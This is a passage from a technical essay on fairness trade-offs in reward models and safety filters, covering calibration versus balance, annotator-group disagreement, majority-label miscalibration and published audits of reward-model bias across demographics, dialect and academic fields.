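The scores are calibrated in both groups. If users receive the response with the higher reward, group a gets a refusal on 3 of the 48 requests that should be answered (6.3%), and group b on 1 of 64 (1.6%). The opposite error is more common in group b, which gets an answer to 7 of the 16 requests that should be refused (44%), compared with 5 of 32 in group a (16%).

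Now the developer shuffles the same pairs and uses the label "the annotator preferred the first response". In each group, every score is 0.9 or 0.1, and the model is right in 72 of 80 comparisons. Positives average 0.82 in both groups, so calibration and balance hold exactly. An audit of the shuffled pairs would find nothing wrong, even though users in group a still had four times the other group's rate of needless refusals.

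Base rates also differ when people rate single responses, such as with a thumbs up or down, or when an outcome reward model learns whether answers are correct. One group may ask harder questions, or the policy may write worse answers in that group's dialect. The theorem then applies in full, even if the reward model was originally trained on comparisons.

Safety filters are the clearest case, because they apply a threshold to each response's score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The groups' predictive values are nearly equal, but their error rates differ at every threshold in the range. A separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates, but the developer then has to know each user's group and treat equal scores differently. The book also argues that the choice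 of error rate should depend on what the decision does. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Similarly, a filter that sends responses to a reviewer may need a different standard from one that blocks them.

Making the filter equally cautious for everyone doesn't help either. Matsui Smola and Smola show that their proof also covers a theorem by Stewart and colleagues, which replaces calibration with the weaker condition that the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups. A filter whose average score is 0.05 below the base rate in each group meets this condition, so it still can't be balanced unless the base rates are equal or the average scores of acceptable and unacceptable responses differ by 1.

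### Fairness in ranking

Researchers in search and recommendation faced these questions before anyone raised them about reward models. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a large recommender system at Google. For a small share of queries, they showed users two randomly chosen items in random order and recorded which one the user clicked. They measured the chance that the system ranks the clicked item above the unclicked one.

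They split this measure into pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, because overall accuracy can hide a tendency to rank one group above the other. Suppose a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B. If the clicked item comes fourth, it ranks above two of the other five, whichever group it belongs to. But if it is a B item and all three A items are above it, the system may be favouring group A regardless of what users want.

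For reward models, whether a pair can mix groups depends on how the groups are defined. If they are groups of users, both responses in a pair belong to the same group because they answer one user's prompt. Pairs can be mixed if the groups are of people the responses describe. For example, a user might ask which of two applicants to hire, and the two responses might recommend applicants from different groups.

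Beutel and colleagues studied a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. In same-group pairs, the system's accuracy was 14.9% higher for other items than for the subgroup. This was a gap in predictability like the one between groups a and b. It came partly from the choice of pairs, because the subgroup's items were more alike and so harder to tell apart. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference. A developer who finds that a reward model is less accurate for one group should try the same check.

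In mixed pairs, other items had a 35.6% advantage. Beutel and colleagues added a training penalty that reduced it to 2.6%, and overall engagement didn't change in most live tests. The original system ranked subgroup items first about as often as users preferred them, but the new one ranked them first considerably more often. The researchers see this as a sign of a general tension between calibration and pairwise fairness. They also prove that calibration doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness, using a model that predicts each group's average click rate for every item in that group. This model is calibrated, but it ranks all items from the more popular group above all the others.

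The formula of Pleiss and colleagues quantifies this tension, although this application is again a derivation and not their own. If the subgroup's item is listed first in every mixed pair, and people prefer it in a share m of those pairs, a calibrated score's average error is (1 − m)/m times as large when people prefer the subgroup's item as when they prefer the other one. If m is 30%, the average error is 2.3 times as large. The two averages are equal only if m is 1/2 or prediction is perfect. In the hiring example, a calibrated reward model would therefore make larger errors, on average, when the better recommendation was the applicant from the less often preferred group.

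Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, extend the approach to more groups and to continuous traits such as age. They point out that when all the pairwise accuracies must match, equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) is the same as equalized odds, by the same symmetry as in randomly ordered comparisons. They also advise treating same-group and mixed pairs separately, because the labels on mixed pairs are sometimes less reliable. For example, someone who knows sport can rank two sports videos but may be a poor judge of a sports video against a cooking show.

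One of their tests used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Raters labelled 55% of comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, compared with 9% of the rest. An ordinary model tended to rank harmless comments with the word above toxic ones without it. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on pairs where only the harmless comment contained the word than on pairs where only the toxic one did. Training with a fairness constraint cut this gap to 1 point and lowered overall pairwise accuracy only from 97% to 96%. The effect on accuracy varied a lot between their five ranking tasks. In one, accuracy fell from 93% to 81%, and in another it rose by a point because the constraint reduced overfitting.

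These measures compare candidates for the same query, but a developer who sorts conversations by risk, so that human reviewers see the worst first, ranks different users' prompts against each other. For this situation, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose xAUC, the probability that a random positive case from one group ranks above a random negative case from the other. They trained a score on COMPAS data that was calibrated in both groups and about equally good at ranking defendants within each, ordering 74% of pairs correctly among Black defendants and 70% among white defendants. When a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

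In the refusal example, a dangerous prompt from group a outranks a harmless prompt from group b with probability 0.91, counting ties as half. A dangerous prompt from group b outranks a harmless prompt from group a with probability 0.75, so the review queue would more often put the harmless prompt first when the dangerous one comes from group b. Kallus and Zhou caution against treating every such gap as unfair when base rates differ. The measure weights positive and negative cases from each group equally, however rare they are in practice, and a developer has to decide whether that is the right comparison for a queue in which most of the dangerous prompts come from group a.

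## When annotator groups disagree about the same response

One annotator can approve a response that another rejects, so its label depends on who judges it, unlike a record of whether a defendant was arrested again. When annotators come from groups with different tastes, the conflict between the fairness criteria is different and mostly more severe.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe each case by a feature vector, which contains all the information the score can use. They assume that people with the same feature vector have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group, so the groups differ only in how common each feature vector is. By contrast, if a developer assigns responses to annotators at random, both annotator groups see the same mix of responses but can differ in how likely they are to approve the same response.

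An ordinary reward model is group-blind. It computes the reward from only the prompt and the response, so a response gets the same reward whichever group judges it.

### Ratings of single responses

Suppose group A approves 80% of responses and group B approves 40% of the same responses. A group-blind score then has the same distribution in both groups, a criterion called independence. Developers normally have to enforce independence, but here it holds automatically. Because the groups' base rates of approval differ, independence rules out sufficiency, and it is compatible with separation only if the score is unrelated to approval. Matsui Smola and Smola don't apply their theorem to annotators, so what follows is a derivation from published results.

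If the base rate is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, a score must average 0.8 to be calibrated for A and 0.4 to be calibrated for B. A single score has only one average, so it can't be calibrated for both. If we measure each group's calibration error as the distance between the average score and that group's base rate, the two errors add up to at least 0.4.

For balance, let t be the average score of the responses that a group approves and u the average score of those it rejects. Balance requires t and u to be the same for both groups. With base rates m_A and m_B, the overall average score is then

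m_A·t + (1 − m_A)·u = m_B·t + (1 − m_B)·u, so (m_A − m_B)(t − u) = 0.

Since the base rates differ, t must equal u, so the responses a group approves can't score higher on average than the ones it rejects. Under the classical theorem, a developer can keep either calibration or balance by giving up the other. Here, an informative score has neither. The classical theorem also makes an exception for perfect prediction, but that is impossible here because no score can match both groups' verdicts on a response that A approves and B rejects.

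In an invented example, both groups rate the same 100 responses:

| | Responses | A approves | B approves | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | 50 | 48 (96%) | 32 (64%) | 80% |
| Score 0.4 | 50 | 32 (64%) | 8 (16%) | 40% |

The average score is 0.6, which is 20 points too low for A and 20 too high for B. An audit that ignored groups would miss these errors because the scores are calibrated for the annotators as a whole. The errors are equal in size only because each group supplies half the ratings. Otherwise, the smaller group would have the larger error. For example, if A supplied 70% of the ratings, a score calibrated on the pooled data would average 0.68, which is 12 points too low for A and 28 too high for B.

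Balance also fails, since approved responses score 0.64 on average for A and 0.72 for B, and rejected ones score 0.44 and 0.52. If the developer sends only the responses that score 0.8, users who share B's taste receive 80% of the responses they would approve, compared with 60% for users who share A's. B's users also receive 30% of the responses they would reject, compared with 10% for A's. It's hard to say which group this favours. B is simply stricter, so A also likes most of the responses B approves.

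The size of the imbalance follows from the fact that both groups have the same average score:

m_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − m_A)(u_A − u_B) = −(m_A − m_B)(t_B − u_B).

In the example, the right side is −0.4 × 0.20, or −0.08. When each response has one true label, a more informative calibrated score has smaller gaps. But with two sets of labels on the same responses, a more informative score has larger gaps, so the usual advice to collect better data and train a better model doesn't help with balance here.

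Equal base rates remove the contradiction between averages, but the groups may still disagree about individual responses. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset of texts that annotators had labelled as ironic or not. Men and women gave the ironic label at similar rates, 32.3% and 30.4%, but the male and female majorities disagreed on 26% of the texts. Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B approve one response, and the figures are reversed for another. Across these two responses, both groups have a base rate of 55%. A group-blind score can be calibrated for both groups only if it gives both responses 0.55, so it can't help choose between them.

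### Comparisons in random order

For randomly ordered pairs, both groups have a base rate of 1/2, so the argument from unequal averages does not apply. The groups' disagreements about particular pairs matter instead.

Let p_g be the probability that a member of group g prefers the first response in a given pair, and let S be the model's group-blind score for that pair. Both average 1/2 over randomly ordered pairs. The average score among the pairs in which group g prefers the first response is

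E[S | Y_g = 1] = E[S·p_g] / (1/2) = 1/2 + 2Cov(S, p_g).

The average among the other pairs is 1/2 − 2Cov(S, p_g). This formula, also a derivation, generalises the earlier one for calibrated scores, because if S is calibrated for group g, its covariance with p_g equals its own variance. A group-blind score has the same variance for both groups, so if it is calibrated for both, it is also balanced. Calibration and balance no longer conflict, and the hard part is calibrating the score for both groups.

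Take a single pair. Group A makes up 70% of the annotators, and its members prefer the first response with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 30%, and its members prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled share is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Group A prefers the response 90% of the time and group B 20% of the time, which gives 69% in the pooled data. Bradley-Terry training on the pooled data moves the reward gap towards ln(0.69/0.31), about 0.80. Training on A alone would give a gap of 2.20, and training on B alone would give −1.39, which reverses the ranking. The pooled score of 0.69 is therefore calibrated for neither group. *PEBS* (2026) describes a similar problem among annotators who use a rating scale differently, where a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

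Only a score of 1/2 is calibrated for both groups. With any other score, the two orders of the pair get different scores, and each score would have to equal both groups' probabilities of preferring the first response. This is impossible because the groups disagree. At 1/2, both orders get the same score, so calibration is measured over the two orders together. The response that A prefers comes first in half of the cases, and so does the response that B prefers, so each group prefers the first response half the time.

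Balance leads to the same answer, because only a score of 1/2 makes the average among positives equal for A and B. With a score of 0.69, the average is 0.65 for A and 0.39 for B. B's average is below 1/2 because the model usually gives the lower score to the response B prefers.

These averages have a practical meaning. If a developer chose between the two responses at random, with probabilities equal to the scores, they would be the chances of satisfying a member of each group. This is how that rule compares with some others:

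| Rule | A satisfied | B satisfied | All annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first response | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Choose the first with probability 0.69 | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First response for A, second for B | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Always choosing the first response satisfies more people than always choosing the second, but it fails four fifths of group B. Flipping a coin is the only group-blind rule that satisfies both groups equally often. Compared with always choosing the first response, it lowers A's satisfaction rate by 40 percentage points and raises B's by 30.

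The pooled share also doesn't show whether the groups disagree. If 69% of A and 69% of B preferred the first response, the score would be the same, and always choosing that response would satisfy both groups equally. Without a record of who made each comparison, a designer can't tell this case from the divided one.

Over many pairs, a score can meet both criteria and still be useful. Suppose that 80% of members in both groups prefer the same response in 80 pairs, and that another 20 pairs divide the groups as above. A developer could score the first 80 pairs at 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the order, and the other 20 at 1/2. This score is calibrated and balanced for both groups. Choosing the higher-scoring response, with a coin flip for ties, would satisfy 74% of each group on average. Always following the pooled majority would satisfy 82% of A and 68% of B, or about 78% overall. So for pairs,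 meeting both criteria means not predicting a preference in the comparisons that divide the groups, and the loss in overall satisfaction depends on how many of those there are.

A developer who wanted to do this would first have to find the divided pairs, and a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide. Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could identify disputed comments in a dataset on the severity of cyberbullying, where all five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of comments. The area under the curve was 0.54, barely better than the 0.50 expected by chance. The developer would also need to know which annotators belong to which group, because a pair that splits both groups 60–40 in the same direction needs no special treatment.

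### Why the majority label misleads

So far the model has learned from every annotator's choice, but developers often collect several judgements of each item, keep only the majority label, and measure calibration against it. In the 70/30 example, the majority prefers the first response. A model that predicted this with 69% confidence would count as correct every time and so look badly underconfident, while one that predicted it with 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated.

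Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* how misleading calibration error can be. They used a dataset in which 100 annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset's creators had picked sentences on which earlier annotators disagreed. Baan and colleagues evaluated an "oracle" that reports the exact share of annotators who chose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an error of only 0.14, even though its predictions were much further from the annotators' answers.

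They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its confidence more or less extreme. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distance between its predictions and the annotators' shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer predictions matched the shares exactly.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance item by item. For a comparison, this is the difference between the score and the share of people who prefer the first response. In the 70/30 example, the score of 1/2 is calibrated for both groups only because the order is random. On the pair itself, it misses A's preference by 0.4 and B's by 0.3. No single score does well for both groups, since the two errors always add up to at least 0.7.

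A later paper, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explains why fitting to majority labels goes wrong. Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data with three clusters, with annotators split 70–30 on one of them. Temperature scaling against the majority labels reduced the calibration error on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error on the annotators' own labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label for the disputed cluster is always the same, so the correction made the model more confident about that cluster, when the disagreement called for less confidence. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bias is always towards overconfidence and that the resulting error grows with disagreement.

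The remedy doesn't require many judgements per item. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn judgement per item calibrated a model as well as the full set did. A single judgement is weak evidence about any one item, but across many items on which 30% of annotators disagree with the majority, about 30% of the drawn judgements will be dissenting ones. A developer who trains a reward model on individual comparisons with the usual log loss is therefore already training it to predict the pooled share of annotators who prefer each response. Problems arise when the developer takes a majority vote before training, or when a benchmark counts the majority's choice as the right answer.

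In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to train language models as judges that estimate what share of a population would prefer one response to another. With the same total number of labels, reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each worked better than supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. For one model, the mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097. The training methods also differed, so the number of prompts may not explain the whole gap. The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair in the role of a random persona. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn a distribution of simulated rather than human preferences.

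Existing reward models seem to match human ratings least well where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares model scores with human preference ratings on 500 items. For one reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.25 over all items but only 0.11 over the 325 most disputed. Part of this drop is probably an artefact, since average ratings on disputed items tend to cluster near the middle, which leaves less variation to predict.

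Learning the pooled share fixes the problem with majority labels but doesn't resolve the conflict between groups. In the 70/30 example, the ideal judge that Li and colleagues want would report 0.69. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one collection of votes may contain subpopulations that the overall distribution doesn't represent.

Bisharat and colleagues measured how well models predicted men's and women's labels on the irony data. They used the Brier score, here a squared distance between the prediction and each group's labels, so lower is better. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.283 for men and 0.318 for women. Calibrating it to the share of annotators who chose each label lowered the scores to 0.212 and 0.249, and training on those shares directly lowered them slightly more, to 0.205 and 0.244. The gap between the groups stayed at about 0.04, which Bisharat and colleagues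 attribute to one shared model giving one prediction per text. They caution that part of the gap may come from noisier labels for women, and that a single split by gender on a low-stakes task is limited evidence.

### Telling the model who is judging

The obvious repair is to give the model the annotator's group as an input. Designers of risk scores have faced a similar choice. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), tools that predict reoffending without knowing a defendant's gender tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men, and including gender can usually correct this. (It also points out that using race or gender may be illegal or publicly unacceptable, and may encourage people to see the groups as inherently different.)

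With the annotator's group as an input, the model can predict 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B in the 70/30 example, and it is calibrated for both. But the original conflict returns, because annotators from different groups now never share a feature vector. The assumption of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore holds, and their theorem applies in full.

In the example with 100 responses, the calibrated scores would be 0.96 and 0.64 for A, and 0.64 and 0.16 for B. Approved responses would then average 0.83 for A and 0.54 for B, and rejected ones 0.67 and 0.30. The gaps between the groups would be 0.29 for approved responses and 0.37 for rejected ones, compared with 0.08 for both under the group-blind score. This is the familiar trade-off, in which restoring calibration makes balance much worse, but the developer can at least choose between the two.

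The conflict is milder for randomly ordered pairs, because balance only requires the scores to be equally sharp for both groups. In the 70/30 example, the average score among positives is 0.82 for A and 0.68 for B, but only because A's annotators agree with each other more than B's do.

Group inputs can work in practice. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, give the model a learned representation of each group, where a group is defined either by the annotators' backgrounds or by the values behind a judgement. Their version for reward models uses the formula

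P(annotator in group g prefers response 1) = σ((r1(g) − r2(g)) / u_g),

where r1(g) and r2(g) are the rewards for group g, and the temperature u_g makes that group's probabilities more or less extreme. Both parts matter. If the groups shared one reward and differed only in temperature, the model could express that B is less certain than A, but never that B prefers the other response.

They tested calibration by plotting observed frequencies against predictions in each group. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means overconfidence. On 990 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by 60 raters, a model trained on majority labels had an average slope of 0.74 across 14 demographic groups. Their model had a slope of 1.02. A simpler model given a description of the group along with the text reached 1.07, so most of the improvement came from including group information. On Anthropic's preference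 data for helpfulness and harmlessness, the slope went from 1.13 to 1.00 and accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. This second test is weaker evidence about disagreement between annotator groups, because its groups are defined by the values associated with each comparison rather than by who made it.

Naming a group in a prompt is less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares language models' performance as judges with and without a demographic profile. The profile brought 10 of 11 base models closer to the group's judgements. Among 12 models also trained to follow instructions, the kind normally used as judges, it helped five, made no difference to two and made five worse. Even the gain for base models may be partly spurious, because their predictions are so spread out that almost any reshaping could bring them closer to a group's answers. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic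 Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) finds that demographic information helps more clearly in predicting the judgement of a group or a whole population than that of an individual. A score can therefore be well calibrated for group B and still be wrong about many of its members.

Even with a score for each group, the developer still has to decide which response to send. If the developer knows a user's group, and users in that group share the tastes of its annotators, the developer can send each user the response their group prefers, which satisfies 87% of people in the 70/30 example. If everyone must get the same response, the developer has to combine 0.9 and 0.2, either inside one reward model or after computing a separate reward for each group. Weighting the two groups by their share of the annotators gives 0.69 again.

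## How large the measured differences between groups are

The groups in the invented examples differ by 15 to 40 percentage points, which makes the conflicts easy to see. Real groups may differ much less, and the theorems matter less in practice as the difference shrinks.

### Annotators

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowd workers pairs of comments, often toxic, that differed only in the group they mentioned, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one. Each worker judged 20 of 1,500 pairs, which the researchers had picked because earlier annotators disagreed about them. Men and women answered almost identically, with an odds ratio of 1.01. For workers whose education ended with high school, the odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times those of graduates. If 40% of graduates accepted it, about 35% of the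 high school group would too. The most extreme ratio was 0.56, for workers who hadn't finished high school, which would mean 27%. Most of the differences therefore amount to a few percentage points, even on pairs picked for controversy.

Labels usually depend far more on the text than on who annotates it. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to differences between tweets, and the other 8% to annotator demographics and residual error combined. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tests what predicts whether a language model's label matches an annotator's. Disagreement among annotators about the text was by far the best predictor, ahead of the annotator's gender, race or education.

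Demographics can explain a small share of the variance in approval even when groups' base rates differ enough to matter. Suppose two groups of equal size approve 55% and 45% of responses. The label's variance is 0.25, and the 10-point difference in base rates contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of it. If a score is calibrated in both groups and approved responses average 0.30 higher than rejected ones, the earlier formula gives an average imbalance of 7 points. A designer should therefore ask for each group's base rate, because the share of variance that demographics explain is a poor guide to whether the theorems matter.

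People with the same demographic profile also disagree with each other. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that language models usually predict a person's ratings better from an identifier for that person than from demographic attributes. The identifier lets the model learn from the person's other ratings.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 49% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice, and 73% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts highlighted substantially overlapping words. This suggests they read the same evidence but applied different thresholds.

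A classifier trained on majority labels from HateXplain matched about 80% of the labels on undisputed posts and 58% on disputed ones. Training on the share of annotators behind each label didn't help. A version with a separate output for each of 106 annotators did worse on disputed posts, at 55%, though it was less confident in its errors. Part of the drop on disputed posts occurs because one annotator changing their mind can reverse a two-to-one label. HateXplain doesn't record annotators' demographics, so the study doesn't test any group criterion, and it doesn't cover reward models. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains many safety ratings of each chatbot conversation and records each rater's demographics.

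### Ratings and choices in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which Choi and colleagues also used for their constrained reward models, is closer to the data that reward models learn from. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts to 21 language models and rated up to four responses on a scale from 1 to 100. Because participants rated responses to their own prompts, a difference between groups may come from what they asked as well as what they liked.

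*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the ratings by group. The average rating was 71 among participants in Africa and 61 in the Middle East, and 67 among women and 64 among men. Some of these differences may reflect how people use a rating scale. If a developer used a single cutoff to label responses "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the base rates would probably differ between groups. But the share of responses that participants chose as the best was between 39% and 41% in every region, because each participant picks one response per turn whatever their taste. Using this label instead removes the difference in base rates, as also happens with randomly ordered comparisons.

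Rankings of the 21 models also vary by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are weaker evidence of regional differences than their size suggests, because PRISM has only 57 participants in Asia and 114 in Africa, and random samples of 100 participants gave widely different results for which of the top ten models was best. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models shown.

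*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a developer would gain by serving each person's own taste. The study brought back 530 of the participants two years later for a blind test. One model had been trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned a representation of each participant. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the personalised model another 1.5 points higher. So in this test most of the gain came from preferences that people share. The method may have missed some differences between individuals, though, so their tastes may be less similar than this result suggests.

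Participants weren't fully consistent with themselves either. Their ratings and rankings of the same four conversations matched on the favourite only 69% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people is therefore noise in each person's answers, which no reward model can predict.

### Agreement between reward models and users

Li and colleagues used PRISM to test nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They split each participant's ratings into pairs of responses to the same prompt and measured how often the reward model ranked a pair as the participant had. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The medians here come from their results for the nine models:

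| Attribute | Participants in the smallest group | Median gap (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 10.1 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 7.4 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 6.0 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 43 | 5.8 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Age | 95 | 4.4 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Education | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Employment | 43 | 3.6 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 21 | 3.1 | 2.0–7.3 |
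| Gender | 20 | 2.3 | 0.8–5.6 |

The three largest gaps are for attributes with tiny groups. The smallest religious group, Sikhs, has three people. An agreement rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points when it is based on 100 independent comparisons, and comparisons from three people aren't independent. Taking the highest and lowest of ten groups then makes the noise look like a gap. For one model, a 10-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant. The results for location and age are more trustworthy, because the groups are larger and the differences were significant for eight of the nine models. Gender differences were significant for only four.

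This test checks whether a reward model is equally accurate across groups, which the theorem doesn't rule out for randomly ordered pairs. It doesn't measure calibration, and a reward model could be equally accurate for two groups while being overconfident in its predictions for one of them.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the role of a member of each group, then compared the average rewards of the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. In a Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 71% chance of preferring the non-religious answer. Non-binary answers averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for women's. The averages are comparable because all groups answered the same questions, and comparing them tests for demographic parity. The test's weak point is its reliance on role-play. When Kirk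 and colleagues had GPT-4o judge conversations in the role of particular PRISM participants, it picked the participant's favourite of four models only 40% of the time. A low reward for "Buddhist" answers may therefore reflect GPT-4o's idea of a Buddhist.

*Reward Model Perspectives* instead uses real answers from US opinion surveys, with 493 questions and 60 groups. It converts a reward model's scores for the possible answers to each question into probabilities and compares them with the share of each group that chose each answer. This is close to testing calibration question by question, but it doesn't test error rates. The choice of reward model mattered more than the group. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven models, where 1 is a perfect match. But on the survey questions, the models tended to rank the groups similarly by how well they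 matched them, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Li and colleagues also propose a repair, called FaRM. It fine-tunes a reward model on pairs of role-played answers to the same question that the model had scored very differently, and minimises

(1 − λ) · E[(r1 − r2)²] + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two answers, θ the model's parameters and θ₀ their original values. The first term pulls the two rewards together, and the second keeps the model close to what it was. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average agreement gap on PRISM fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its score on the harder chat questions of a standard benchmark fell from 84.9 to 73.9, and its score on reasoning from 94.5 to 86.1.

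That is a lot to give up for 2.4 points. As Li and colleagues note, a model that gave every response the same reward would minimise the first term. It would also agree with every group equally rarely, so some of the narrowing may come from the model becoming less informative. They report that agreement rose for some poorly served groups, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. However, they chose the best version by its results on the test data, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

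### Dialect

The 4-point drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found on African American Language is an average across 17 reward models. Every model did worse, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Like the test on PRISM, their test checks for equal accuracy but not calibration.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower rewards to African American Language itself, which is a question about demographic parity. When they converted texts into the dialect by rule, every model gave higher rewards to the White Mainstream English version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in the dialect, paired with human translations, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. Students who spoke the dialect had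 rated the output of the conversion rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier test, so the models may have been penalising unnatural text. The second comparison is also limited, because the researchers had to score the texts with an empty prompt, an input that is rare for reward models.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) attached the same correct answer to two versions of a reasoning problem, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Eight of ten reward models showed a significant difference in average reward between the versions. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and their direction depended on the subject. Answers to programming problems scored 0.43 higher with the standard version, while answers to planning problems scored 0.14 higher with the AAVE version.

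It's unclear whether these differences mean anything, because only the prompt changes, not the answer. In another test, Elle kept the prompt fixed and scored single words and word fragments as responses. Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in the standard texts. That comparison is sound, but scores for isolated words and fragments are weak evidence of how a model scores whole responses.

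### Average rewards on different prompts

The same doubt affects the largest audit of average rewards. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song and colleagues gave eight reward models 2,000 published abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract to match a paper's title, and the response was the real abstract. The fields stand for groups of users with different occupations. The researchers assume that the abstracts are equally good, because experts wrote them all, and that a fair reward model would therefore give each field the same average reward.

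The differences in rewards between fields were statistically significant for every model, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. With 16,000 abstracts, though, even a small difference is statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that an abstract's field accounts for about 3% of the variance in rewards for the model with the smallest differences and 18% for the one with the largest.

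The audit tests demographic parity. Because it treats every abstract as a good response, it also tests whether good responses score equally well in every group, which is half of balance. It can't test the other half because it includes no bad responses, and it doesn't test calibration.

The objection to it is that Bradley-Terry training leaves the offset for each prompt undetermined. For any function f(x) of the prompt x,

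σ(r(x, y1) + f(x) − r(x, y2) − f(x)) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

so adding f(x) to the reward leaves the loss the same on every comparison, however much data the developer collects. Let f be 3 for every physics prompt and 0 for every economics prompt. The gap between the two fields changes by 3 points, yet the model makes the same predictions about what people prefer. Song and colleagues score only one response per prompt, so they can't separate f from the model's opinion of the abstract.

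They also summarize the differences by dividing the largest gap between fields by the model's average reward. They get values from 10% to 263% and conclude that better reward models are fairer. But adding a constant to every reward changes this percentage without changing the gap. If two fields average 2 and 3, for example, adding 5 to all rewards reduces the percentage from 40% to 13%. This makes it a poor measure of the differences between fields. Nvidia's Nemotron has the second-smallest percentage of the eight models but the second-largest test statistic.

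The offsets may not be arbitrary, since for five of the other seven models, the averages by field have a correlation above 0.8 with Nemotron's. Something common to the models must produce this pattern, perhaps similar training data or a shared reaction to the length and style of abstracts in each field. But no annotator's choice supports these offsets, even if they are consistent across models.

Some developers compare rewards across prompts, either by applying a fixed threshold or by keeping the highest rewards in a whole dataset. If physicists' rewards have an offset of −3, these methods would discard some good answers to physicists, whatever caused the offset. The offset has no effect in best-of-N sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt. The audit therefore measures a real disadvantage for some uses of a reward model and possibly none for others.

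Researchers could avoid the problem by scoring two responses to each prompt and comparing the margins. For example, they could pair each paper's real abstract with the abstract of another paper in the same field. The offset would cancel, but the margins would be comparable only if the wrong abstracts were equally wrong in every field.

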